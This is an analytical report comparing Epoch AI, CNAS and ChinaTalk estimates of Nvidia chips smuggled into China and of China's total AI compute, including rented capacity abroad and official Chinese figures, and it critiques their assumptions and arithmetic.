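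Epoch AI then reduces its estimate in two ways. It assumes that reports of smuggling are about 80% accurate, with a 90% interval from 61% to 94%. It also adjusts, case by case, for chips that never reached China. For Megaspeed, it assumes that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 missing chips reached China. For Super Micro, it assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of servers did, although prosecutors quantified only about $510 million. It uses the higher minimum because prosecutors also said that Company-1 couldn't have stored or used so many servers and that most of them went to China.

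Finally, the model divides by the detection rate to allow for smuggling that nobody reported:

smuggled compute = alleged compute × accuracy × share that arrived ÷ detection rate

Using a single arrival share for all the cases makes the calculation easy to do by hand. The 60% share used here is illustrative, but it gives a result close to Epoch AI's.

1. Of the 282,000 H100e in the alleged cases, 80% accuracy leaves about 226,000.
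2. If 60% of that arrived in China, the known cases account for about 135,000 H100e.
3. If those cases are 25% of all smuggling, the total is about 540,000 H100e.

Epoch AI's simulation gives a median of 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. In the hand calculation, a detection rate of 10% raises the total to about 1.35 million, and a rate of 80% lowers it to about 170,000. Uncertainty about the detection rate alone is almost enough to produce the whole interval.

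The total also depends on how many chips in the two largest cases reached China. If the detection rate is 25%, and three-quarters of the Super Micro servers and all the chips in the ten smaller cases reached China, the total ranges from about 430,000 H100e if none of Megaspeed's missing chips went there to about 790,000 if all of them did.

Epoch AI may also have overestimated how many H100e the Super Micro orders represent. The server prices used earlier for the court cases imply between 83,000 and 102,000 H100e for the full $2.5 billion, rather than Epoch AI's 141,000. Using that range lowers the hand calculation from 540,000 to 430,000–470,000. But Megaspeed's customs records show an average of only about $34,000 per chip, even though more than half of the hardware was Blackwell. If Company-1 paid similar prices, Epoch AI's conversion is about right.

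### Where the detection rate comes from

Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips. Epoch AI bases its median estimate partly on estimated detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (about 33%). It considers chip smuggling more like financial fraud than drug smuggling. Investigators who catch a repeat offender can find earlier shipments that were missed by searching old records, so they may detect far more shipments than they intercept.

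This is a reasonable argument for a rate above the share of chips that customs officers seize, but it doesn't establish 25%. A tax authority knows who its taxpayers are and can audit a random sample of them to learn what its ordinary checks miss. No comparable public sample exists for exported chips. Software that CNAS has proposed to let owners prove that their chips aren't in China could provide one.

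Smuggling cases also take time to surface. Epoch AI's April 2026 count covered shipments as recent as December 2025, and the share of those that had come to light by then was probably lower than it will eventually be. If so, dividing by 25% gives too small a total.

The size of the cases could instead lower the estimate. A $2.5 billion scheme involves more people and paperwork than a suitcase of chips, so investigators are more likely to notice it. If they detect 50% of the compute in schemes as large as Super Micro's and Megaspeed's but only 10% in smaller ones, the known cases imply a total of about 390,000 H100e, with the same reductions as before. The estimate of 540,000 assumes a single detection rate for schemes of all sizes. It implies that about 400,000 H100e remained undetected, nearly three times the compute in all the Super Micro orders by Epoch AI's count.

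Epoch AI's report gives two different 90% intervals for the rate. The main text has 10% to 80%, while a note has 10% to 60%, with a median of 24.5%. The note is probably closer to what the simulation used. Epoch AI uses lognormal distributions for several other inputs, and the median of a lognormal distribution is the square root of the product of the interval's two ends. This gives 24.5% for the note's range, which matches its stated median, and 28% for the main text's range. The discrepancy hardly affects the central estimate of smuggled chips, but it changes the low end. In the hand calculation, a rate of 60% gives about 226,000 H100e, compared with 170,000 at 80%.

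Nvidia's figures leave out smuggling that prosecutors haven't found. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* quotes a company spokesperson as saying that diversion amounted to "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases". The spokesperson doesn't say what the percentage is a share of. If it is a share of the world's AI compute, the claim is consistent with the 26,000 to 102,000 H100e in the prosecutions described earlier, which would be between 0.1% and 0.5% of that total. The spokesperson also calls the diverted chips "a drop in the bucket" next to China's domestic compute, but Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling would be roughly a third of the compute China has.

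### From dealers' sales to a total

Epoch AI's second calculation, which it calls the resale side, multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, as CNAS did. The *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors, near the middle of that range, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell the chips. For 2025 there was less reporting on the number of dealers, so Epoch AI widens the range to 20–200.

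Sales per dealer are harder to estimate. Some sellers told reporters they had dozens of chips a month, one said customers ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000. The model assumes 204 to 12,000 chips a year, again following CNAS. It allows for even larger sales during the H20 ban of April to July 2025, because the *Financial Times* reported that one dealer, Gate of the Era, had sold almost $400 million of chips in that period.

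Some buyers arrange their own imports without using a public seller. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips go through dealers whom reporters could find, and it raises its total to cover the rest. It considers a high share plausible because Chinese law doesn't forbid selling the chips, so dealers can advertise.

A rough estimate for 2024 depends heavily on how much a few large dealers sell. Multiplying the middle values of the two ranges, about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips per dealer, gives 120,000 chips, or about 146,000 after adding sales that bypass dealers. But if sales per dealer follow a lognormal distribution, the largest dealers pull the average up to about 2,700 chips, which raises the total to about 247,000. To narrow the estimate, reporters would need to learn how much the largest dealers sell, and those dealers have the most to lose by talking.

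Epoch AI's model also assumes that dealers' sales are partly correlated, with one random factor that affects the whole market and another for each dealer. Treating each dealer's sales as independent would make the range for the total too narrow, because good and bad years would cancel out, while assuming that all dealers always sold the same amount would make it too wide.

The median resale estimate is about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. The deals that Epoch AI could count individually total about 53,000 H100e, of which the $1 billion reported by the *Financial Times* accounts for some 44,000. The median resale estimate is thus about 13 times the known deals, while the diversion estimate is less than twice the known cases. Epoch AI gives the diversion estimate more weight because it has more cases with specific quantities.

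### How averaging changes the result

In each round of the simulation, Epoch AI takes a weighted average of one diversion result and one resale result. The final median is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This median is closer to the resale estimate of 700,000 than to the diversion estimate of 530,000, even though the diversion estimate has more weight.

Averaging raises the median because both sets of results contain a few very high values, which pull up any average that includes them. Suppose a result from either set is equally likely to be 200,000, 500,000 or 1.4 million, so that both sets have a median of 500,000. The averages of the nine possible pairs have a median of 800,000. Averaging also narrows the interval, because extreme values become rarer. A result from either set is 1.4 million a third of the time, but the average is that high only when both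 results are, which happens one time in nine. Epoch AI acknowledges both effects.

A narrower interval makes sense if the two sides' errors are independent, because one side will often be too high when the other is too low. But both sides estimate the same number, and possibly only one is right. Another method would pick one side's result in each round of the simulation instead of averaging the two. If both sides follow lognormal curves and the simulation picks the diversion side 60% of the time, the median is about 590,000 H100e and the interval runs from about 190,000 to 1.9 million. Averaging with a 60% weight on the diversion side nearly reproduces Epoch AI's published figures, so the difference comes almost entirely from how the two sides are combined.

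Epoch AI also publishes quarterly figures, but these are little help in determining when smuggling happened. For 2024, it divides the annual total according to how many H100s Nvidia had made a quarter earlier. The steady rise from 18% of the year's total in the first quarter to 33% in the last therefore reflects Nvidia's production rather than any record of smuggling.

### CNAS and ChinaTalk

In *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) thought smuggling volumes were still fairly low but expected them to grow. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, took a similar view in *AI Chip Smuggling into China*. A 2025 CNAS study estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024.

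CNAS modelled two smuggling routes. In the first, smugglers use shell companies to buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers. In the second, they set up real cloud companies abroad, order large numbers of chips directly from manufacturers and send some of them on to China. The second route resembles the later allegations about Megaspeed. But CNAS's 90% interval, from about 17,000 to 772,000 chips, is so wide that almost any plausible level of smuggling would fall within it.

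ChinaTalk combined CNAS's estimate for 2024 with its own simulation for 2025 to reach a total of 452,000 H100e. The table uses the figures from Epoch AI's comparison, which converts CNAS's chip counts into H100e.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e | 90% interval, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
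| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000 to 565,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000 to 1.29 million |
| ChinaTalk, with CNAS for 2024 | total | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | total | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.59 million |

The totals are not exact sums of the yearly figures, because adding the medians of skewed estimates doesn't give the median of their total. In its total, ChinaTalk counts CNAS's 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100e, reasoning that smugglers would mostly choose H100s and H200s. Epoch AI assumes that about a third of them were A100s, which reduces the figure to 103,000 H100e.

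Differences in chip mix explain about half of the gap between Epoch AI's total and ChinaTalk's. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that about 83% of smuggled chips were H100s or H200s, compared with 67% in CNAS's model. For 2025, it assumes that roughly half were Blackwell chips, while ChinaTalk's figures imply about 30%. The average smuggled chip is therefore equivalent to 1.42 H100e in Epoch AI's estimate and about 1.20 in ChinaTalk's. With ChinaTalk's average, Epoch AI's 466,000 chips would equal about 557,000 H100e. The remaining gap of about 105,000 H100e comes from Epoch AI's higher chip count.

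The evidence suggests that Blackwells made up a large share of the chips smuggled in 2025. The *Financial Times* found that the B200, a Blackwell chip, was the most widely available smuggled chip that spring, and prosecutors say the Super Micro defendants diverted B200s too. But these sources cover only a few months and one network, so they may not represent the whole year.

### Why agreement between the estimates is weak evidence

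Each of the three median estimates for smuggling falls within the other estimators' intervals, but the estimates share many sources and assumptions. ChinaTalk's total includes CNAS's number for 2024. Epoch AI's resale calculation takes its ranges for dealers and sales largely from CNAS. CNAS researchers Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist and ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria also gave feedback on Epoch AI's report, which probably improved it but makes it less useful as an independent check.

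Epoch AI's two calculations overlap as well. Five cases, including the student with six chips, appear on both the diversion and resale lists, but they total only about 9,000 H100e. The *Financial Times*' $1 billion figure may overlap more, because its reporters repeatedly came across Super Micro servers, some of which could be the ones in the indictment. The larger problem is that both calculations depend on what reporters and investigators found. If they missed an entire route into China, both estimates would be too low.

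The Super Micro indictment also led ChinaTalk to raise the minimum in its model, and its median for 2025 rose by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. The increase of 72,000 H100e is about five times what the $510 million that prosecutors specified would buy at the H100 price in the Lui case. An estimate that already allows for undetected smuggling implies that large cases should occasionally come to light. If each one still raises the median, the model probably allowed for too little undetected smuggling.

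Trade statistics are a more independent check because they don't rely on dealers or prosecutors. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, reports the mismatch between Chinese and Malaysian records described earlier. At the prices Juniewicz uses, the mismatch could represent 91,000 to 131,000 H100e, less than half of even the low end of Epoch AI's estimate. The two estimates are compatible because Malaysia is only one smuggling route, but the trade data can't confirm a total of 660,000. The check is not fully independent, because Juniewicz also wrote Epoch AI's smuggling report.

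Subtracting the chips with known owners from Nvidia's output cannot show how many were smuggled, because errors in the ownership data can be larger than the number smuggled. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) reports that an error corrected on 15 April 2026 had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, more than Epoch AI's median estimate of all the compute smuggled to China.

### New claims since April 2026

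Epoch AI added the smuggling estimate to its ownership data on 30 April 2026. In November it still listed the report with its original date and a median of 660,000 H100 equivalents, although it had marked other reports as updated. There is no sign that Epoch AI has revised the estimate, even though several larger claims have appeared since.

The Information reported in November that a network linked to Megaspeed had helped move about 240,000 chips worth at least $7.5 billion into China. Reuters could not verify this, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. The number exceeds both the 157,000 chips on Epoch AI's list of cases and the 136,000 that customs records show Megaspeed importing by November 2025. If the 240,000 figure is right, either other companies supplied some of the chips or many arrived later.

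Megaspeed may have done more business than the customs data show. Reuters reviewed internal company records listing $13.3 billion in contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). That is nearly three times the value of the imports. But contracts can fall through, and the same server could be counted in both a purchase and a sale.

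The chips in The Information's report were mostly H100s and H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI*. That doesn't fit well with Epoch AI's assumption that 80% of Megaspeed's missing chips were B200s. Replacing the Megaspeed entry on Epoch AI's list with 240,000 H100e would bring the total for the alleged cases to about 411,000. At a detection rate of 25%, the hand calculation would then give about 790,000 H100e instead of 540,000. But finding a network of that size would also mean investigators had detected more of the smuggling than Epoch AI assumed. If the true total were still 540,000, the detection rate would rise to about 36%. A newly discovered case can therefore raise the estimate, the detection rate or both.

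SemiAnalysis's estimate is larger still, at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware in China, and it says the Commerce Department has come to a similar conclusion. It hasn't published a chip count, so Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* divides the power by each chip's rating and gets 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s. That would be between 2.1 million and 3.75 million H100e, entirely above Epoch AI's upper limit. However, SemiAnalysis may have counted the power for whole data centres. If the other equipment draws as much power as the chips, the range falls to between 1.1 million and 1.9 million, overlapping the top of Epoch AI's interval. SemiAnalysis's figure may also include chips that arrived in 2026. Outsiders can't tell how much of the difference between the two estimates is real without SemiAnalysis's underlying count.

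In *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*, Fernholz credits Epoch AI with an estimate of about two million chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. This figure is probably a mistake, because Epoch AI's report gives a median of 466,000 chips for those years and an upper limit of about 1.1 million.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, gives a figure of 276,000 smuggled chips for 2026. Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) reports that this assumes smugglers would get 4% of planned American production. The Hudson Institute, another think tank, cites the Institute for Progress's forecast of that production as 6.89 million B300-equivalents, 4% of which is about 276,000, so the figure counts B300-equivalents rather than individual chips. At about 2.5 H100e each, that is some 690,000 H100e in one year, slightly more than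 Epoch AI's median for 2024 and 2025 combined. The Institute for Progress used the assumption to compare export policies, so it isn't evidence of how much smuggling took place in 2026.

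## Estimates of China's total AI compute

Smuggled chips are only part of the compute that China can use. Analysts have estimated the total by adding up chips from every source, and by working backwards from how much AI people and companies in China use. China's government also publishes its own figure. The central figures run from about 1 million to 2.8 million H100e, but some include chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, while others cover only chips inside China.

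### Adding up the supply

ChinaTalk's supply count, from the spring of 2026, has four parts.

| Part | H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Remote access | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

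The lower and upper ends of the interval for the total are almost exactly the sums of the four lower ends (1.75 million) and the four upper ends (4.8 million). That would be correct if all four estimates were certain to be too high or too low together. If their errors were independent, they would often offset each other, and the interval would shrink to roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. The estimates of legal imports and Huawei chips both rely on Epoch AI's data, so they may share errors. Errors in the estimates of smuggled and rented compute may offset each other. An analyst might count a server as smuggled from Malaysia to Shanghai when it is still in Malaysia and rented to a Chinese customer, but it belongs in the total either way.

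Huawei accounts for about 701,000 H100e, or 78%, of the domestic part. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, is next, with 470,000 chips that are so weak they amount to only 70,500 H100e. Cambricon adds 44,000 H100e, Hygon 27,000, Baidu's Kunlunxin 26,000, and five smaller makers a combined 37,000. The count is slightly too low because several of the smaller makers' figures stop in mid-2025 and ChinaTalk leaves out two companies, Tsingmicro and Sunrise, for which it found no chip specifications. "Domestic" also includes the Huawei chips built from TSMC dies and Korean memory.

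Whether Huawei or Nvidia supplies more of China's compute depends on the smuggling estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia, at least in rated performance. Huawei also leads in ChinaTalk's figures if one counts only legal purchases, which total about 441,000 H100e for Nvidia. If nearly all the smuggled chips are Nvidia's, adding them roughly doubles its total to 893,000 and puts it ahead of Huawei. Epoch AI seems to have made its comparison before it added smuggled chips to its data.

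Excluding remote access, ChinaTalk estimates China's total at about 1.8 million H100e. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is 660,000, which it considers roughly a third of China's compute, implying a total of about 2 million. Using Epoch AI's smuggling figure in ChinaTalk's sum also gives 2 million. The two organisations' other figures largely agree because ChinaTalk takes most of them from Epoch AI.

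Even estimates of legal imports rely partly on inference. Epoch AI estimates sales of the chips Nvidia designed for China largely from the country's share of Nvidia's revenue. China made up 19% of Nvidia's data-centre sales while the H800 was available and about 13% of its revenue in 2024. A wrong assumption about prices or the mix of chip models would therefore distort the chip count.

### Compute rented abroad

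A Chinese company that rents chips abroad signs a contract with a cloud provider, sends over its data and programs, and has its engineers run the machines remotely. Until the rules changed in November 2026, companies had little reason to hide such deals, but nobody required them to report how much they rented.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres to train their latest language models. It adds that Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity for five to seven years. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, or about 37,500 H100e. At least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries, though they may not have obtained it.

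Reaching ChinaTalk's median estimate of 1.03 million H100e for all remote access would take 27 deals the size of Tencent's, but a single project could supply most of it. ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle have a cluster in Johor, in southern Malaysia, which ChinaTalk calls the biggest variable in its estimate. Citing SemiAnalysis, Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expected the two companies' largest cluster in Southeast Asia to reach perhaps 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer of 2026. If a B300 counts as 2.5 H100e, that is 625,000 H100e, or about 60% of ChinaTalk's median. A delay at the Johor site could change the estimate by hundreds of thousands of H100e.

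ChinaTalk calculated its median by simulation. It gave each known project a range of possible sizes, which was narrow for the Chinese company INF Tech, whose chip count is confirmed, and wide for most others. It then applied a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. Like the detection rate in the smuggling estimates, the multiplier corrects for what has gone undetected, and it is just as hard to measure. "Neoclouds", smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, are the least understood. ChinaTalk has heard many stories of Chinese customers asking neoclouds for capacity but doesn't know how many neoclouds agreed.

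King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, looked for the limits instead. For the upper limit, she started with the roughly 20 million H100e of American-designed chips sold from 2022 to 2025:

1. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves about 16 million.
2. Removing the compute that American AI developers have reserved leaves about 11 million.
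3. Sorting through the remaining unnamed buyers leaves about 9 million that anyone could rent.

Chinese companies could have used all 9 million only if nobody else had rented any, so this upper limit is a poor guide to actual use. King's lower limit of 670,000 H100e comes from the deals that journalists and companies have reported. If those reports are accurate, she thinks the true number is probably close to the lower limit.

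The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access could make up a quarter of China's compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. By ChinaTalk's count, it already made up 36% in the spring of 2026. King's lower limit of 670,000 rented H100e fits the institute's estimate better, since it would be 27% of the total when added to the 1.8 million H100e inside China. The estimates could also converge if the stock inside China grows to 3 million H100e, because 1 million rented H100e would then be a quarter of the total.

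ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. This is hard to reconcile with the reports of Alibaba and ByteDance training models in Southeast Asia. During training, chips constantly exchange data with other chips in the same data centre, so the distance to China matters mainly when engineers load the training data and collect the finished model. OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* summarises press reports from June 2025 about Chinese engineers who avoided the delay in loading data by carrying it to Malaysia on hard drives and renting Nvidia servers there.

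A reader of ChinaTalk's article suggested that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle. ChinaTalk's doubt does hold for compute scattered over many sites, since a company can't easily combine chips in Johor and Japan for a single training run. A million rented H100e in dozens of places are less useful for training than the same number in two or three large clusters.

Chinese companies' use of rented compute may have been about to grow quickly. After the new American licence rule came out in November 2026, the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). At $35,000 per H100e, the price in the Lui case, that revenue equals the price of 1.3 to 1.8 million H100e, more than ChinaTalk's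 estimate of the total Chinese companies were renting that spring. The forecast is only a rough guide to Chinese demand, because the rule may also deter other customers in the countries it covers. Nvidia expects no loss of revenue, since it has a backlog of other buyers.

### Working backwards from workloads

ChinaTalk's second estimate, by a different author, starts from how much computing China's AI services need. The two authors compared results only after finishing, and both had arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. ChinaTalk gets there in four steps:

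1. Chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, video generation and surveillance keep about 237,000 H100e running around the clock.
2. Serving chips do useful work about 55% of the time, because operators need spare capacity for busy hours. Dividing by 55% gives 431,000 H100e of installed chips.
3. Training adds about 128,000, for a total of roughly 558,000.
4. Only about 20% of all the chips China has acquired are in use at any moment. Dividing by 20% gives 2.8 million.

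The 55% utilisation figure covers chips that are already serving users, while the 20% figure covers the whole stock, including chips in transit, in new data centres or in reserve.

The first step relies on many guesses. Business use is the largest item, at about 50,000 H100e. ChinaTalk started from OpenAI's disclosure that about 200 organisations had each processed more than a trillion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) in a year, and that about 9,000 had each processed more than ten billion. At 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, that takes at least 41,000 H100e running all year. ChinaTalk then added a rough allowance for OpenAI's competitors and assumed that Chinese businesses use 40% as much as American ones. It considers any result from 20,000 to 70,000 H100e plausible.

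Recommendation systems account for another 30,000 H100e, although many of them run on more specialised chips. Surveillance, military and industrial uses account for 45,000, the number ChinaTalk is least confident in. China has 600 to 700 million cameras, and there is almost no public evidence of military use.

ChinaTalk's figure for casual users, one of the smaller items in its estimate, doesn't fit with the rest. It assumes that 300 million casual users, at 1,000 tokens a day each, need only about 1,000 H100e. At the rate it uses for businesses, they would need about 15,600. Casual questions may go to smaller, cheaper models, which would explain part of the difference. Using the higher number would add about 130,000 H100e to the final total, because the two divisions turn every H100e of running inference into about nine H100e of stock.

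For training, ChinaTalk took the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model and raised the number by half, assuming that Chinese developers understate their compute use. It then estimated the needs of five large developers, ten medium-sized ones and five linked to the state or the military, along with video, image and self-driving models. The total was 298 million H100e-hours a year, about 71 times the adjusted V3 figure. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilisation, each chip supplies 2,336 hours a year, so training requires about 128,000 H100e.

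ChinaTalk's estimates for individual uses add up to 558,000 H100e. The other four-fifths of its 2.8 million total comes from assuming that only 20% of the stock is in use. ChinaTalk bases that assumption on conversations and on figures others have proposed, and considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible. At 10%, the total would be 5.6 million H100e, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million.

The match with the supply count is therefore weak confirmation. The supply interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million corresponds to utilisation of 31% down to 12%, nearly the same range ChinaTalk considered plausible before comparing results, so almost any utilisation rate it might have chosen would have produced a total within that interval.

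The last step may also count some idle chips twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20% as the share of chips that are doing anything at a given moment, so it should divide only the compute that is actually running by 20%. That compute is 237,000 H100e for inference plus an average of about 34,000 for training, which gives only 1.4 million. ChinaTalk instead divides the installed base of 558,000, which already includes spare capacity for busy hours and the idle months between training runs. A chip at half load is arguably still doing something, which would justify most of the inference figure but not the training one. The workloads therefore probably imply less than 2.8 million H100e at 20% utilisation.

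There is some evidence that many AI chips in China stand idle. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2025), a state research institute, found that the load on AI data centres varies widely, and singled out those built by local governments and state-owned companies as needing improvement. But it didn't give a national average. The asking price of an H200 server in China tripled in a year, which probably wouldn't have happened if four-fifths of the country's compute were idle. Many chips could still be idle despite the price rise if they are mostly older or Chinese models that buyers of Nvidia servers don't want.

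Low utilisation is also less plausible for rented chips, because their users pay for the time. If half of ChinaTalk's 1.03 million rented H100e were in use, they would cover 513,000 of the 558,000 H100e that Chinese workloads require. The 1.8 million H100e inside China would then be needed for only 45,000 H100e of work. Either ChinaTalk has missed a lot of demand, or Chinese companies rent less than it estimates, or the chips inside China are almost entirely idle.

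The 20% utilisation rate can't stay fixed for long either. ChinaTalk calculates that if inference grows fivefold in 2026, China will need about 11 million H100e by the end of the year at that rate. Companies would more likely use their idle chips. With a stock of 4 million H100e, they could handle the fivefold increase at 57% utilisation. An estimate based on workloads can therefore miss a large change in the stock, because more use may only mean fewer idle chips.

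### The government's figures

China had 1.59 million petaflops of "intelligent computing" capacity at the end of 2025, the second most in the world, according to its National Data Administration (CCPIT, *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power*, 2026). A petaflop here means a million billion operations per second. The figure comes from the agency's annual report on China's digital development, published in full on 8 June 2026.

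The conversion to H100e depends on the precision of the operations. An H100 performs about 0.99 petaflops at 16 bits and twice that at 8 bits, so China's total is about 1.6 million H100e if the figure refers to 16-bit operations and 0.8 million if it refers to 8-bit ones. Xinhua, the state news agency, specifies 16-bit operations in its account of the report, so 1.6 million is the better conversion. Most AI chips, like the H100, are twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so the result is comparable with other totals in H100e.

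The lower number could still be right if data-centre operators reported inflated ratings. Chipmakers often advertise a speed that assumes the chip can skip zeros, which is typically twice its speed without skipping them. If the reported total used these ratings, it would be equivalent to only 0.8 million H100e.

The government can observe only part of this capacity. In December 2025, a national monitoring system covered 857,000 petaflops, of which 96,000 were available for central dispatch (Gao, 2025, *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB*). Even if all the monitored capacity was AI compute, it would make up only 54% of the published total. The rest presumably came from surveys, company reports or estimates. It is also unclear how many smuggled chips the total includes, since companies might not want to report them to officials.

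The official total was 780,000 petaflops in August 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025), and it doubled within months. The increase equals about 820,000 H100e. By comparison, the Ascend chips that SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to ship in all of 2025 come to about 550,000 H100e, and Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled that year is 480,000. Unless most of those chips went into use in the last few months, part of the increase probably came from counting data centres that earlier figures had left out.

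China's total AI compute had reached 2.4 million petaflops by the end of June 2026, up 50.9% in six months, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). At 16-bit precision, that is about 2.4 million H100 equivalents (H100e).

A lower private estimate, from the research company IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur, put China's AI compute at 725,300 petaflops in 2024 and forecast 1,037,300 for 2025 (Gu, 2025). If these are also 16-bit figures, the forecast equals about 1.05 million H100e, a third less than the official total for the same year. The forecast predates information about that year's smuggling and Huawei shipments, but it is still well above the August figure of 780,000 petaflops.

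The official report also counts 42 clusters with at least 10,000 AI chips each, or at least 420,000 chips in total. If all were Huawei 910Cs, 420,000 chips would equal about 320,000 H100e, a fifth of the official total. Unless many of the clusters are much larger than the minimum, most of China's compute is in smaller installations, which are better suited to deployment than to training the largest models.

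### Why the totals differ

Epoch AI's database of chip imports, introduced on 27 October 2026, combines customs records with data on domestic production to measure where chips end up. According to Epoch AI, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. ChinaTalk concludes that China has access to about an eighth of the world's compute, but its own numbers, 2.8 million out of 20 million H100e, give 14%.

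Rented chips account for nearly all of this gap. Without them, ChinaTalk's figure for China falls to 1.8 million H100e, or 9% of 20 million, slightly below Epoch AI's share.

Sources differ in how they attribute rented chips. If ByteDance rents a chip from Oracle in Johor, the import data assign it to Malaysia. Epoch AI's chip database, which Epoch AI says tracks ownership rather than use, assigns it to Oracle. ChinaTalk adds it to China's total. All three are correct, but only ChinaTalk's method shows that a Chinese company is using the chip. The import data are more useful for estimating what China would keep after a ban on rentals.

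Smuggled chips are another reason the estimates differ. The import data miss servers that enter China under a false label, but they can include servers that the exporter hid if the Chinese importer declares them correctly.

The amount of compute implied by a 10% share also depends on the date, because the world's stock grows so fast. The world had 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, so China's 10% was 2 million, which agrees with Epoch AI's other work. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, the world would have had about 41 million H100e by the end of September 2026, and a 10% share would be 4 million. China almost certainly didn't add 2 million H100e at home in nine months, so the 10% probably describes the period since 2022 better than the latest quarter.

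Other totals are lower because they include only verified compute. The Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's list of known computing clusters and treated the Chinese figures as a lower bound because the list covers few of China's sites.

| Estimate | Date | What it counts | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, supply | spring 2026 | chips in China and rented abroad | 2.8 million |
| ChinaTalk, supply | spring 2026 | chips in China only | 1.8 million |
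| ChinaTalk, workloads | spring 2026 | chips in use, plus assumed idle chips | 2.8 million |
| Epoch AI, from its smuggling report | end of 2025 | chips in China | about 2 million |
| Chinese government | end of 2025 | AI compute in China | 1.6 million |
| Chinese government | June 2026 | AI compute in China | 2.4 million |
| IDC and Inspur | forecast for 2025 | AI compute in China | 1.05 million |

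Three of the figures for chips inside China around the turn of 2026 fall between 1.6 and 2 million H100e. ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's figures share much of their data. The Chinese government's figure doesn't depend on either, so it is the best independent check available, though how far it can be trusted depends on what the government counted.

### H200 deliveries and the forecast for 2026

ChinaTalk's total leaves out the H200s that Chinese companies had ordered but not yet received. Few had reached the mainland by November 2026. In January, Chinese authorities approved purchases of more than 400,000 by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Nvidia restarted production for China in March but had no revenue from these sales yet, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). By May, Washington had licensed ten Chinese companies to buy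 up to 75,000 chips each. The companies still hadn't received any because they had held back after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026).

In August, ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* puts this at 2.5% of the January approvals, but that counts only one of the two deliveries, which together come to about 5%. By November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each. Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter to 25 October were enough for about 64,000 H200s, which would supply six companies with about 10,000 each.

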